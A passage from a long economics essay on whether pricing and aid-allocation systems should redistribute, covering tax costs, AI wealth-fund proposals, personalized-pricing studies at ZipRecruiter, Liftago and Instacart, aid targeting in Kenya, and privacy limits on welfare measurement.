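One reason may be that many people think pre-tax incomes are deserved. In a survey by the economist Matthew Weinzierl, a large share of Americans said these incomes were at least partly deserved. IPSP's *Value in equality* (2025), a policy brief on why demand for redistribution has stagnated, gives similar weight to whether people think the poor deserve help. It also cites racial antagonism and a preference for equal opportunities over equal outcomes, but warns that most of the research covers only Western countries.

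The experiments show that the form of redistribution matters to people. They don't directly show that voters ignore losses caused by other policies, because no participants were told about such a loss and then asked about taxes.

Liscow also estimates that the US tax code redistributes only about a ninth as much as it would need to if it were the only means of redistribution. That figure depends heavily on the benchmark. Under one of the models he draws on, everyone would receive $11,900 a year in cash and pay about 60 percent tax on earnings between $9,800 and $24,500. The model also predicts 13.8 percent unemployment, which is enough reason for many legislators to reject it regardless of their views on what people deserve.

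### What it costs to move a dollar

Even willing voters would need to know how much redistribution costs. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2020), in *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies*, calculated this for 133 US policies using the marginal value of public funds (MVPF):

MVPF = what recipients would pay for the policy / its net cost to the government.

The net cost includes later effects on the budget. If a $1 payment leads someone to work less and pay 25 cents less in tax, the net cost is $1.25 and the MVPF is 0.80. A cash payment that changes nobody's behavior has an MVPF of 1.

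The MVPF also measures what a tax costs the people who pay it. Estimates for cuts in top tax rates start at 1.16, so raising $1 of revenue from top earners costs them at least $1.16. Based on the MVPFs of housing vouchers and food stamps, spending that dollar on either program gives poor households benefits worth between $0.65 and $1.04. At the lowest estimate for the tax, top earners therefore lose between $1.12 and $1.78 for each dollar of benefit to poor households.

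That range can serve as a rough benchmark for redistribution through prices. In the earlier example of poor sellers and rich buyers, the price gap cost buyers $1.41 per dollar delivered, which is within the range, while the minimum price cost them $2.82. Under the income weights with an aversion of 1.4, a dollar for someone at half the median income counts 18 times as much as a dollar for someone at four times the median, so even $2.82 would be worth paying if nothing cheaper were available.

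The upper end of the tax estimates is much less certain. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser estimate that the 1981 cut in the top rate from 70 to 50 percent paid for itself, which gives it an infinite MVPF. On that estimate, reversing such a cut would raise no money to redistribute. But the margin of error runs from below 1 to infinity, so we can infer little from the estimate about what a higher top rate would cost today.

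The highest returns came from spending on the health and education of poor children, where MVPFs averaged more than 5. Four expansions of children's health insurance returned $1.78 to the government for each dollar it first spent, because the children later earned more and paid more tax. Such spending is a very cheap way to redistribute, but it does little to compensate a 50-year-old who lost a factory job because of a policy.

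### Who receives extra profit

Losers could also recover some of their losses as shareholders, but they would need to own a good part of the companies that gain, and most people own very little. According to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*, households between the 50th and 90th percentiles of wealth held 11.6 percent of the shares and mutual funds that US households owned in the first quarter of 2026. The bottom half held 1.1 percent, which leaves 87.3 percent for the richest tenth.

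The richest 1 percent hold about half of US households' corporate equities and mutual fund shares. The Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* puts their holdings at $28.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2025. The companion series for the 90th to 99th percentiles puts the next 9 percent's holdings at $20.9 trillion.

| Households, by wealth | Share of household-owned stock | Part of an extra $6 in profit |
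|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | about 50% | $3.01 |
| Next 9% | about 37% | $2.22 |
| Next 40% | 11.6% | $0.70 |
| Bottom half | 1.1% | $0.07 |

The last column shows how the seller's gain of 6 from perfect price discrimination in the ten-buyer market would be divided if it all went to US households in these proportions. The bottom half would get 7 cents in total. Ownership has also become more concentrated. The group between the 50th and 90th percentiles held 21.2 percent in the third quarter of 2002, nearly twice its present share.

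These figures leave out shares in workplace pension plans, which more people have. They also cover only households, but Acland's estimate depends on counting university endowments and other nonprofits. That estimate gives a shareholder's dollar about the same weight as a median household's. Profit may therefore spread more widely than the table suggests, but this hardly returns it to the customers who paid the higher prices.

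### Proposals to share the gains from AI

Several proposals would settle in advance how to share the gains from AI. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they become enormous, for example more than 1 percent of the world's output. No leading AI company appears to have signed one. At today's level of output, a 1 percent threshold would apply only once a company made more than $1 trillion a year in profit, and many people could lose out long before that.

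Public wealth funds would start sooner. *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a bill by US senator Bernie Sanders that would make AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales hand over half of their stock to the fund. A seven-member board would vote the shares, and the fund could pay out 5 percent of its value each year. Sanders estimated an initial dividend of about $1,000 per person. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), a critical blog post, notes that his office valued the fund at $7 trillion, 5 percent of which is about $1,000 for each American.

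The cash would be difficult to raise. The fund couldn't sell its shares, so the companies would have to pay dividends worth 5 percent of their market value every year, and Sanders acknowledged that many of them don't yet make a profit.

Some AI executives support milder versions. OpenAI has suggested a fund that gives every citizen a stake in growth from AI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated having leading AI companies give up 5 percent of their equity, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. At Sanders's valuations and payout rate, that equity would pay about $100 per person a year. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has mentioned a universal basic income funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies may want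 a public stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make money.

By late 2026 none of these funds existed. President Trump said in June that the public could become a partner in the industry. However, *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (IANS, 2026), a news account of a congressional research report, said nobody had published details of his talks with companies as of July. The same report warned that Sanders's bill could face a constitutional challenge if it passed. In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne proposed a National AI Dividend Fund in August, in *A Piece of the Machine*. In October, Cameron still described the American fund as an idea in circulation. The closest working model is Alaska's oil fund, which Liscow reports paid residents an average of $1,300 a year between 2009 and 2018.

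Taking stock from AI companies may be politically easier than raising ordinary taxes. In a July 2026 poll, most Americans said AI companies should hand over half their stock (Tilo, 2026, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*). This fits Liscow's theory, since people may put company stock in a different silo from their own wages.

But an equal dividend doesn't target the people who lose. Someone whose job disappears would get the same $1,000 as someone whose shares doubled. Sanders's bill also applies only to AI businesses, so a supermarket chain that bought pricing software from one and used it to raise profits would presumably keep the extra money.

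### Fix taxes or change the objective?

People who want taxes to do all the redistributing can accept most of this evidence and draw the opposite conclusion. If Trade Adjustment Assistance replaces almost none of the losses, Congress can expand it. An expanded program would reach everyone who qualifies, whereas weights in one retailer's software help only that retailer's customers. A legislature that refuses to tax the rich is also unlikely to make retailers favor the poor, and few retailers will do so voluntarily.

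Liscow's own experiments provide some support for this side. People liked an account for healthcare, food and housing far more than cash, and such an account is also a transfer program. Changing the form of transfers might therefore achieve much of what he wants without altering any other policy.

Liscow replies that governments should redistribute a little in many areas, because the first small departure from efficiency usually wastes little. As a rule of thumb, doubling a distortion quadruples the waste, so ten similar policies, each distorting behavior a tenth as much as one large policy, together waste a tenth as much. He also notes that courts and agencies adopt efficient rules on expert advice, while the taxes that should accompany those rules must pass Congress.

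His argument is strongest for a public agency, which can't set taxes but chooses how its software ranks projects or applicants. It is weaker for a private seller, whose owners would pay for the redistribution and could refuse.

The most useful evidence would come from changes that shifted income in only some places, such as a court ruling or a ban on personalized pricing that applied in some states but not others. Researchers could follow taxes and benefits there for ten years to see whether legislators compensated the people who lost income. In a survey experiment, they could tell people that a new policy had hurt a group and test whether those people then supported higher transfers to it. Researchers would also need to know how much it costs to deliver a dollar through prices, to compare with the $1.12 to $1.78 it costs through taxes.

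Suppose that in the ten-buyer market the government restores part of the 3 that the top buyers lose under perfect discrimination, and that each dollar restored costs the seller's owners $1.50. The table shows how much a dollar to the owners must be worth, relative to a dollar to those buyers, for perfect discrimination to beat the uniform price at each level of compensation.

| Share of the buyers' loss restored | Lowest relative value of an owner's dollar |
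|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| One seventh | 0.48 |
| One third | 0.44 |
| Two thirds | 0.33 |
| All | 0 |

If compensation covers between a seventh and a third of losses, as it did after the China shock, the designer faces almost the same choice as with no compensation. The weights stop mattering only if the buyers get all of their money back.

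## Who gained and who lost when sellers personalized prices

If governments compensate for only part of a loss, a designer needs to know who loses when a seller personalizes its prices, and how much. Two studies, one of a recruiting website and one of a taxi app, estimate the gains and losses for thousands of real customers. In both cases, the seller could only guess how much each customer was willing to pay.

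### Two experiments at ZipRecruiter

ZipRecruiter matches job seekers with employers and charges only the employers. In 2015 it charged small firms $99 a month. Dubé and Misra describe two experiments they ran with the company that year in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2022). In the first, the site quoted each of 7,867 new customers a monthly price picked at random from ten options between $19 and $399. Doubling the price from $99 to $199 reduced the share who subscribed by only a quarter, from 24 to 18 percent.

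Before seeing a price, customers had answered questions about their company and the job they wanted to fill. Dubé and Misra turned the answers into 133 variables, such as the job's location and whether it came with medical insurance, and trained a model to predict each customer's chance of subscribing at any price. Each customer's personalized price was the one with the highest expected revenue. An extra subscriber cost the company almost nothing, so revenue and profit were nearly the same. The personalized prices ran from $126 to $6,292, with a median of $277, compared with $327 for the best uniform price.

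The second experiment tested the model on new customers. ZipRecruiter quoted about a quarter of them $99, a quarter $249 and the rest their personalized price, capped at $499. Personalized prices brought in $41.59 per customer, including those who didn't buy, compared with $37.79 at $249 and $22.57 at $99. The model's predictions had been close, at $41.05, $38.37 and $25.50. The 10 percent gain over $249 could be luck, since a gap like this would arise about 7 percent of the time if the two schemes were equally profitable.

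Nobody can observe consumer surplus directly, so Dubé and Misra calculated it from their model. The table shows the changes per potential customer per month. The profit in the last row comes from the second experiment, and the other figures are estimates based on the first.

| Personalized prices | Uniform price for comparison | Change in profit | Change in consumer surplus | Change in total surplus |
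|---|---|---|---|---|
| No maximum | $327 | +$7.56 | −$23.82 | −$16.26 |
| Maximum of $499 | $327 | +$3.20 | −$1.94 | +$1.26 |
| Maximum of $499 | $249 | +$3.80 | −$12.07 | −$8.27 |

Without a maximum, consumer surplus falls by 25 percent and total surplus falls too. The model predicts that 12 percent of customers would subscribe with or without personalization, so personalization adds no sales and only replaces some firms that value the service highly with others that value it less, as with the two towns in Farboodi and colleagues' model. With the maximum, 13 percent subscribe and total surplus rises slightly. The first row is also the least certain, because about a quarter of the personalized prices were above $399, the highest price tested.

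Under personalized pricing, 63 percent of customers would pay less than a uniform price of $327, while a minority would pay much more. But ZipRecruiter never charged $327. Every personalized price in the first set was above the $99 it was charging at the time, and at least half were above the $249 it adopted a month after the first experiment and kept until at least 2021. Dubé and Misra chose $327 because they reasoned that a maturing company would eventually learn its most profitable price. That is a reasonable baseline, but whether most customers gain from personalization depends entirely on what the company would otherwise charge.

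### When a more even split outweighs a smaller total

Dubé and Misra also asked whether the verdict changes if it matters how surplus is spread among customers. With Vᵢ as customer i's surplus and N as the number of customers, they measured consumer welfare as

S = ((1/N) Σ Vᵢʳ)^(1/r).

At r = 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of r give more weight to customers who get little surplus. Without a maximum price, personalized prices and the uniform price of $327 tie at r = 0.06, and personalized prices are better at any lower value.

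In the earlier formula for utility, the exponent on income was 1 − ε, so an r of 0.06 corresponds to an aversion of 0.94. A customer with half as much surplus as another then gets 1.9 times the weight. The 0.94 is lower than the 1.4 in Circular A-4, but the two aren't directly comparable, because Dubé and Misra's weights depend on how much a firm gains from ZipRecruiter, not on its income. A rich company with little need to hire would therefore get a high weight.

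The threshold also depends on the price used for comparison. Compared with the $249 that ZipRecruiter charged, personalized prices capped at $499 lower welfare by 1.3 percent at r = 0 and raise it by 15 percent at r = −1. They therefore become better at a level of aversion between 1 and 2.

### Taxi fares in Prague

In *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time*, Buchholz, Doval and colleagues (2025) studied Liftago, a taxi app in Prague. When a rider requests a trip, nearby drivers bid for it, and the rider chooses among offers with different fares and waiting times. A rider who picks a cheaper taxi that arrives later reveals something about how much they value their time. Buchholz and colleagues used 1.9 million requests made between 2016 and 2018 to estimate how sensitive each rider was to fares and to waiting.

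Buchholz and colleagues simulated personalized fares, which Liftago never charged, for the most common route between 7 p.m. and midnight. They assumed that the app would set riders' fares and drivers' pay to maximize its own profit. The money columns are in thousands of dollars.

| How fares are set | Requests that become rides | Riders' surplus | Drivers' profit | App's profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
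| Drivers bid and the app takes 10% | 62.6% | 1,109 | 1,093 | 417 | 2,619 |
| App sets fares without rider data | 47.1% | 739 | 259 | 1,171 | 2,168 |
| App also varies fares by waiting time | 47.8% | 751 | 249 | 1,179 | 2,179 |
| App personalizes fares | 50.5% | 722 | 293 | 1,262 | 2,277 |

Most of the harm to riders comes from letting the app set fares, which reduces their surplus by a third before the app uses any data about them. Personalizing fares reduces it by only another 2 percent. Personalization also raises drivers' profit by 13 percent and total surplus by 5 percent, because lower fares attract riders who would otherwise have turned down every offer. Charging more for a shorter wait, on the same terms for every rider, gives riders slightly more surplus than either alternative in which the app sets fares.

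In the simulation, 62.5 percent of riders are better off with personalized fares than with uniform pricing. Surplus nearly triples for the riders most sensitive to both fares and waiting, and it halves for the least sensitive. The simulation holds the riders' other options fixed, so it doesn't account for a rival app undercutting the highest fares.

### Random prices at Instacart

Prices can differ between shoppers without being personalized. In September 2025, volunteers put the same groceries from the same store into their baskets on Instacart, a US delivery app, at the same time. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), produced with Consumer Reports, covers the 193 of 437 volunteers who sent in usable screenshots. Different shoppers saw different prices for 74 percent of items. For those items, the highest price averaged 13 percent above the lowest, and whole baskets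 differed by about 7 percent. At one Seattle supermarket, the same basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93.

The price differences had no meaningful relationship with shoppers' income, race, age or gender. This fits Instacart's explanation that it assigned shoppers to prices at random, although 193 people across five tests are too few to rule out small differences between groups. Instacart says it never based the tests on personal data, demographics or individual shopping behavior, but it told the researchers that brands advertising on the app may use behavioral data to target discounts.

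When prices are random, chance determines which shoppers lose, not how much they want the product or how rich they are. Groundwork Collaborative estimates that the differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year if it bought all its groceries through Instacart and got the high prices every time. The researchers saw each shopper's prices only once, so they can't tell whether the same people kept getting the high ones.

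ZipRecruiter's first experiment was also a random price test. A seller can use the results of such a test to choose a better uniform price, as ZipRecruiter did, or to train a model that personalizes prices. The Instacart evidence shows only that the company tested prices. The Associated Press reported on December 22, 2025, that Instacart was stopping the tests (*Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay*).

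### How close sellers come to perfect price discrimination

Dubé and Misra estimate that, without a maximum price, ZipRecruiter's personalized prices would earn about 30 percent of what perfect price discrimination would. The best uniform price would earn about 25 percent, so personalization would capture only about a fifteenth of the remaining 75 percent.

For customers left out of the training data, the model correctly predicted 77 percent of the time whether they would subscribe. But only about 23 percent of customers subscribed across the ten prices, so predicting that nobody would subscribe would have been right about as often. The model still helped with pricing, which depends more on differences in the chance of a sale than on correct yes-or-no predictions. Two neural networks trained on the same customer information gave broadly similar results, which suggests that the information,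 rather than the algorithm, limited the predictions.

Demographic data alone may be worth even less. Dubé and Misra cite Benjamin Shiller's estimate that using it would raise Netflix's profit by 0.8 percent. Buchholz and colleagues had a record of each rider's choices, but personalized fares still left riders with 32 percent of total surplus, compared with 34 percent under uniform pricing. Both data sets are from 2015 to 2018, and a seller in 2026 may well know more about its customers.

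A seller's imperfect information doesn't necessarily help buyers, although Bergemann and colleagues showed that some ways of segmenting customers would. Dubé and Misra tried 62 combinations of customer information, and all of them left customers with less surplus than a uniform price of $327 did. The best combination for customers preserved 87 percent of that surplus. Giving the seller less information didn't reliably protect customers. They kept 1.4 percent more surplus when the seller used all six types of information than when it used one particular set of three.

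### Poor customers or uninterested ones

Supporters of personalized pricing often assume that the people who pay less are poorer. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argues that price-sensitive customers often have lower incomes, so discounts for them can improve equity. Elsewhere, CCIA describes what appears to be the ZipRecruiter experiment and says the winners were shoppers on tighter budgets "or with less urgent needs". These two groups may be very different, and income weights would favor only the first.

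ZipRecruiter's customers were companies, so the experiments can't show whether poorer households gain. The firms that gained tended to be small and to be hiring part-time staff. The more benefits a job offered, the less likely the firm was to gain. A firm offering good benefits may have more money, but it may also have more to gain from finding the right person.

The taxi data don't link riders' choices to their incomes. In a survey by the app, riders reported earning $15.23 an hour on average, compared with an average of $9.15 for Prague, so even the price-sensitive ones may not have been poor. But while riders on average would pay about $14 to save an hour, those with above-median sensitivity to fares and below-median sensitivity to waiting would pay only $4.91, as one might expect of people with low wages.

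The largest gains from personalization went to riders who were very sensitive to both fares and waiting. Riders with above-median sensitivity to both would pay $14.66 to save an hour, slightly more than the average rider. They readily turned down a taxi that was expensive or slow, which suggests less that they were poor than that they had good alternatives or didn't much want the ride. At the other extreme, some riders may have cared little about the fare because an employer was paying.

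Augias and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that customers with a low willingness to pay benefit from personalized prices, but neither study tested whether those customers were poorer.

### Which objectives the results favor

A designer who maximizes total surplus would choose personalized taxi fares over the app's uniform ones. For ZipRecruiter, the designer would personalize prices only if they were capped at $499 and the alternative was a uniform price of $327. Letting taxi drivers bid produces 15 percent more total surplus than personalized fares do, so the designer has more reason to limit the app's control over fares than to give it more data.

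The results are more consistent for the third position, because fully personalized prices reduced consumer surplus in every comparison with a uniform price. How much this matters depends on α, the weight on consumer surplus. The taxi app and its drivers together gained about 7.5 times what riders lost. ZipRecruiter, with the maximum price in place and a uniform price of $327 as the alternative, gained 1.65 times what its customers lost. If α is two thirds, so that a buyer's dollar counts double, the designer would personalize the taxi fares but not the subscriptions.

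The Instacart tests give some support to the case for equal prices. Shoppers objected and the company gave in, although the evidence didn't show any group of shoppers losing systematically.

Without income data, nobody can properly apply distributional weights to either study. The taxi results suggest that a designer should include workers in the calculation, because personalized fares gave drivers about twice what they took from riders. If riders are richer than drivers, which is likely but unmeasured, personalized fares are probably better than the app's uniform ones under the second position, even if the app's profit is given no weight.

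These verdicts change easily, which supports the fourth position. If ZipRecruiter's customers voted for whatever cost them less, 63 percent would choose personalized prices over a uniform price of $327, but a majority would choose a uniform price of $249 over personalized prices. A designer could show this by reporting profit, consumer surplus and the number of losers separately, and by comparing personalized prices with more than one uniform price.

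### What a decisive study would record

A decisive study would follow households for a year or more. A seller would randomly assign some to personalized prices and the rest to the uniform price it would otherwise charge. Researchers would link purchases to each household's income after taxes and benefits, and separately measure how much the household needs the good, for example by recording illnesses or the purpose of a taxi ride. They could then estimate how much of the variation in prices reflects income.

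The study should also record rivals' prices and what other spending households cut. Ecer (2026), in *The Political Economy of Widespread Algorithmic Retail Price Discrimination*, expects sellers to take the most surplus in markets such as housing and healthcare, leaving people with less to spend on other things. Ecer, an economist at the consultancy Compass Lexecon, notes that little research on price discrimination accounts for both income and these wider effects.

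Where an experiment is impossible, sales records can still narrow the estimates of how much consumers gained or lost. *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (2026) derives formulas for the largest and smallest changes in consumer surplus consistent with observed prices and sales. Suppose, for example, that a group's price falls from $10 to $8, its purchases rise from 100 to 130, and its tastes stay the same. Its surplus rises by at least $200, which is what it saves on the 100 units it was already buying. The gain is at most $260, because the extra 30 units can't be worth more than $10 each to people who didn't buy them at that price.

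Places that ban personalized pricing could provide such records from before and after the ban. If researchers could match the records to buyers' incomes, they could apply distributional weights to each group's gains and losses without guessing which groups are poor.

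## Can a system measure what each objective needs?

Researchers can match a few thousand purchases to buyers' incomes for a study. A system that sets prices or hands out aid every day needs such information about everyone it affects, and exactly what it needs depends on its objective.

| Objective | What the system must observe | Possible sources |
|---|---|---|
| Total surplus | Willingness to pay and the cost of supply | Price tests, bids, the seller's accounts |
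| Weighted gains | The same, plus each person's income or need | Tax records, household surveys |
| A guaranteed share for buyers | The gain from each trade | Price tests and the seller's true costs |
| No single total | Reports that mean the same thing from different people | Votes, rankings, ratings |

### Why purchases don't reveal need

Suppose a person's utility is the logarithm of the money they have left, plus an amount b if they own a heater. Someone with income y will pay up to the price v at which buying and not buying are equally good:

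ln(y − v) + b = ln(y), so v = y(1 − e^(−b)).

A cleaner who earns $10,000 a year and a lawyer who earns $100,000 would each pay at most $100 for the heater. The formula gives a b of 0.01005 for the cleaner and 0.00100 for the lawyer, so the heater adds about ten times as much to the cleaner's utility as to the lawyer's. Yet both would buy at $99 and neither would buy at $101. No series of price tests can detect the difference in utility, because the tests measure only v, which depends on both y and b.

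Watching more purchases helps only a little. For small purchases, v is close to y × b. If one shopper would pay ten times as much as another for every good, the first may be ten times as rich or get ten times as much utility from each good. Comparing a shopper's purchases shows which goods they want most, but not how much a dollar matters to them.

Total surplus counts a $100 gain the same whether it goes to a rich person or a poor one. Income weights can correct for this once the system knows both incomes, but income doesn't separate need from taste among people who earn the same. A designer who wants to favor the sickest buyers of a drug therefore needs their health records too.

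### Aid for the poorest or for those who gain most

Relief agencies have to measure both how poor people are and how much aid would help them. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) compared the two criteria using a trial in western Kenya by the charity GiveDirectly, which Niehaus co-founded. GiveDirectly randomly selected some of the trial's 653 villages and gave every household there with a thatched roof $1,000, about three quarters of an average household's annual spending, in three payments over eight months.

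The researchers surveyed households before the transfers and again 9 to 31 months after the transfers began. For each of 4,749 eligible households, they used 16 facts from the first survey, such as household size and whether the family owned livestock, to predict how much the household would have per person without the transfer and how much the transfer would add. They made these predictions with random forests, which average many decision trees, and never used a household's own later results to classify it.

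They then compared the half of households predicted to have the lowest living standards (the most deprived) with the half predicted to gain the most (the most impacted). The table shows actual averages in dollars adjusted for local prices. Living standards are per person and gains are per household.

| Outcome | Most deprived, without transfer | Most impacted, without transfer | Gain of most deprived | Gain of most impacted |
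|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 503 | 911 | 247 | 405 |
| Assets | 53 | 336 | 154 | 188 |
| Income | 170 | 323 | 79 | 94 |

Only 26 percent of the most deprived half of households were also in the half that gained most when the outcome was consumption or assets, and 45 percent when it was income. Random selection would give an overlap of about 50 percent. Larger households gained more from the same payment and also had more per person without it. The most deprived households more often had a young or an elderly head. Choosing recipients by how much they gain would therefore tend to pass over widows and old people, and Haushofer and colleagues warn that it could deepen existing inequalities.

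The difference in living standards is much more certain than the difference in gains. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in consumption gains runs from $268 more for the most impacted half to $31 more for the most deprived half. The differences in asset and income gains could easily be due to chance.

To compare the rules, the researchers weighted each dollar received by someone with consumption y by e^(−αy), so a higher α favors the poor more strongly. They calculated that choosing the most deprived half becomes better only when α exceeds about 0.012 for consumption and assets, or 0.010 for income. At average consumption, an α of 0.012 corresponds to an inequality aversion of almost 9, compared with the 1.4 in Circular A-4. In the published version, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) conclude that targeting only the most deprived is unattractive unless preferences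 are "extremely redistributive".

The group averages suggest a much lower threshold. People in the most impacted half consume 1.81 times as much as those in the most deprived half, and their households gain 1.64 times as much. With the income weights used earlier, the two rules would tie at an inequality aversion of about 0.83. At an aversion of 1.4, a dollar to the most deprived half counts 2.3 times as much as a dollar to the most impacted half, so its gain of $247 is worth $567, compared with $405 for the most impacted half. Averages leave out differences within each half, but those differences seem unlikely to raise the threshold tenfold. A designer should recalculate the threshold before relying on it.

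The result also depends on which outcome is measured. Both halves gained equally on an index of food security, which covers things like skipped meals, but the most impacted half gained about twice as much in total food spending, partly because a large household's gain looks small once it is divided among its members.

### Predicting who will gain

Choosing households by gain requires a prediction that nobody can check for any one household, because no household both gets the transfer and goes without it. Ordinary regression, which many aid programs use to score households, predicted gains poorly in Kenya. It predicted that the households it selected would gain $816 in consumption, but they gained $354. The random forest predicted a gain of $325 for the households it selected, which gained $443.

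Need was hard to predict too. Of the households that turned out to be in the poorer half, the forest had placed only 63 percent in its most deprived half, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Household data also don't show which family members are in need. IGC (2025), a research centre on economic growth, cites evidence that most underweight women and undernourished children in sub-Saharan Africa don't live in the poorest households.

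Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, reanalyzed five randomized trials of grants to poor families in India, job training, class sizes, acupuncture and a sore throat remedy. They gave a model part of the outcomes in advance to imitate accurate estimates of who would benefit. Choosing people by estimated benefit then clearly beat choosing the worst off. This usually held even when the researchers biased the data or gave extra weight to the worst off. But in most of the trials, the available information was too poor to estimate benefits accurately.

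Evidence from other aid programs fits this. *From Tokens to Policy* (2026) studied a cash program in northern Ghana and found that no household survey answer reliably predicted who gained more, perhaps because the program had already selected very similar households. *Cash versus Kind* (2021) used machine learning in Rwanda to predict which families would do better with cash than with a nutrition program. The predictions for different outcomes hardly agreed, so even precise targeting brought only modest gains on broad measures of welfare.

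Better data also cost money that could have gone to recipients. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) models an agency that must pay to learn each person's welfare. If the agency could help 30 percent of the population by spending nothing on data, and measuring a person costs at least 70 percent as much as helping one, sampling individuals is no better in the worst case than a lottery. Giving aid to everyone in the poorest districts can still beat a lottery if districts differ enough.

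Some designers might prefer to copy the priorities of an existing program. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022) shows how to infer those priorities from who receives aid. In *Who Is Prioritized?*, Liu, Ling and Lin (2026) applied the method to Dibao, China's minimum income program, using data on 3,102 households, 265 of which began receiving aid. Their model kept 96 percent of its ability to explain who got aid when they ignored predicted gains in food and education spending, but lost a third of that ability when they stopped it from favoring lower incomes.

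Dibao therefore seems to follow need much more than expected gains. However, the measure of need and the predicted gains were both based on the same seven household characteristics, so one explanation could often replace the other in the model. Like a purchase, an allocation can result from several combinations of motives.

### Learning while allocating

An agency that hands out aid repeatedly can learn from the results. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh, 2026) studies a system that distributes a few identical resources, such as visits by health workers, in each round. The system sets each person's chance of a visit and then observes how much each person visited benefited.

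Suppose each round has one visit, worth an average of 3 to one patient and 1 to another. The best probability of giving the visit to each patient depends on the welfare function.

| Objective | First patient's chance | First patient's average gain | Second patient's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 100% | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| Largest product of gains | 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
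| Largest gain for whoever gains least | 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

A system that maximizes the product doesn't need to estimate the 3 and the 1 because, as with the plans for Ana and Ben, rescaling one person's benefits doesn't change the product's ranking. A system with either of the other two objectives has to learn them. If the first patient's early visits go badly by chance, a system that maximizes the total and relies on its averages may stop visiting that patient and never discover its mistake. A system that protects whoever gains least gives every patient some chance of a visit, so it keeps learning about them all.

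Pardeshi and colleagues propose an algorithm that keeps a range of plausible values for each person's benefit and acts as if the highest were true. The range stays wide for people the algorithm has rarely selected, which leads it to select them again. This works for many welfare functions, from the total benefit to the benefit of the person who gains least. The total shortfall from imperfect choices grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds only about double it.

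These guarantees assume that the system can observe benefits and that people's average benefits never change. The model also sets everyone's utility without a visit to zero, so it protects whoever gains least from visits, who may not be the poorest or sickest person. An agency that cares about poverty has to measure it separately.

### Why protecting the worst off makes privacy harder

Differential privacy is a guarantee that changing one person's data can't change the probability of any result by more than a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. Systems usually achieve it by adding random noise in proportion to how much one person's data could change the result.

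Suppose 1,000 households have welfare scores between 0 and 1. Changing one household's score moves the average by at most 0.001, but it can move the lowest score by as much as 1. To protect privacy, a system that publishes the lowest score may therefore need to add 1,000 times as much noise as one that publishes the average, which would make the published score useless. With income weights, the amount of noise falls in between because it depends on the largest weight. Acland's cap of 5 on the weights would limit the noise.

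Inequality measures have a similar problem in small groups. *Differential Privacy for Generalized Entropy Indices of Income Inequality* (2026) uses the example of a group with incomes of 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12. If incomes can range from 1 to 20, changing one person's income could, in the worst case, move a standard inequality index by about five times its value for this group.

*Tradeoffs in Privacy, Welfare, and Fairness for Facility Location* (Fish, Gonczarowski and colleagues, 2026) studies who is worse off when a system must protect privacy while choosing where to put a public facility. Suppose 51 people live at one end of a 10-kilometre road and 50 at the other. To minimize total travel, a clinic should go at the end with 51. If one person moves to the other end, the clinic should go there instead, but a system that protects privacy can't react strongly to one person's location. With the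 privacy parameter ε set to 1, in at least one of these two cases there is at least a 27 percent chance that someone will live 5 kilometres or more further from the clinic than they would without privacy.

Putting the clinic at the wrong end raises total travel by only 2 percent, so a system that measures only the total would score the two ends almost equally. Fish and colleagues also show that the largest individual loss can be small when people cluster around the middle, and that it shrinks as the population grows. The conflict is therefore worst for small or sharply divided populations.

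Aid programs can avoid part of the problem with a weaker form of privacy, which Jacobsen and Kohli use. Each household learns only its own result, and that result may depend fully on its own data. The system adds noise to the cutoff for aid, which depends on how many households fall below each level and so barely moves when one household's data changes. The very poorest still get aid, and in large populations privacy adds little to the loss of total welfare. But neighbors may still see who receives the money.

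Privacy can also leave a system with almost nothing to measure. *Differentially Private Multicolor Discrepancy and Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (2026) considers how to divide indivisible goods without causing much envy when everything about a person's valuations is private. In that case, a division that ignores the valuations gives a worst-case guarantee of the same order as the best possible one.

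### Misreporting

People have a reason to misreport when their answers affect what they pay or receive. An equal split rewards buyers who understate how much they value the good and sellers who overstate their costs. If the seller in the ten-buyer market claims that a unit costs 1 when it costs nothing, the split prices rise from 0.50, 1 and 1.50 to 1, 1.50 and 2, and profit rises from 10 to 15.

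A system that maximizes total surplus can discourage false bids with the well-known Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges each person the loss that their presence causes to others. Suppose three people would pay 1, 2 and 3 for a single internet connection. The third gets it and pays 2, because the second would otherwise have gained 2. No one can benefit from bidding anything other than their true value. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) describes a version that also protects privacy but produces somewhat lower welfare.

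A profit-seeking seller has little reason to use the mechanism when supply is plentiful. In the ten-buyer market, every buyer would pay zero because there are enough units for everyone and nobody displaces anyone else. The mechanism doesn't suit a relief agency either, because the people the agency most wants to reach have the least money.

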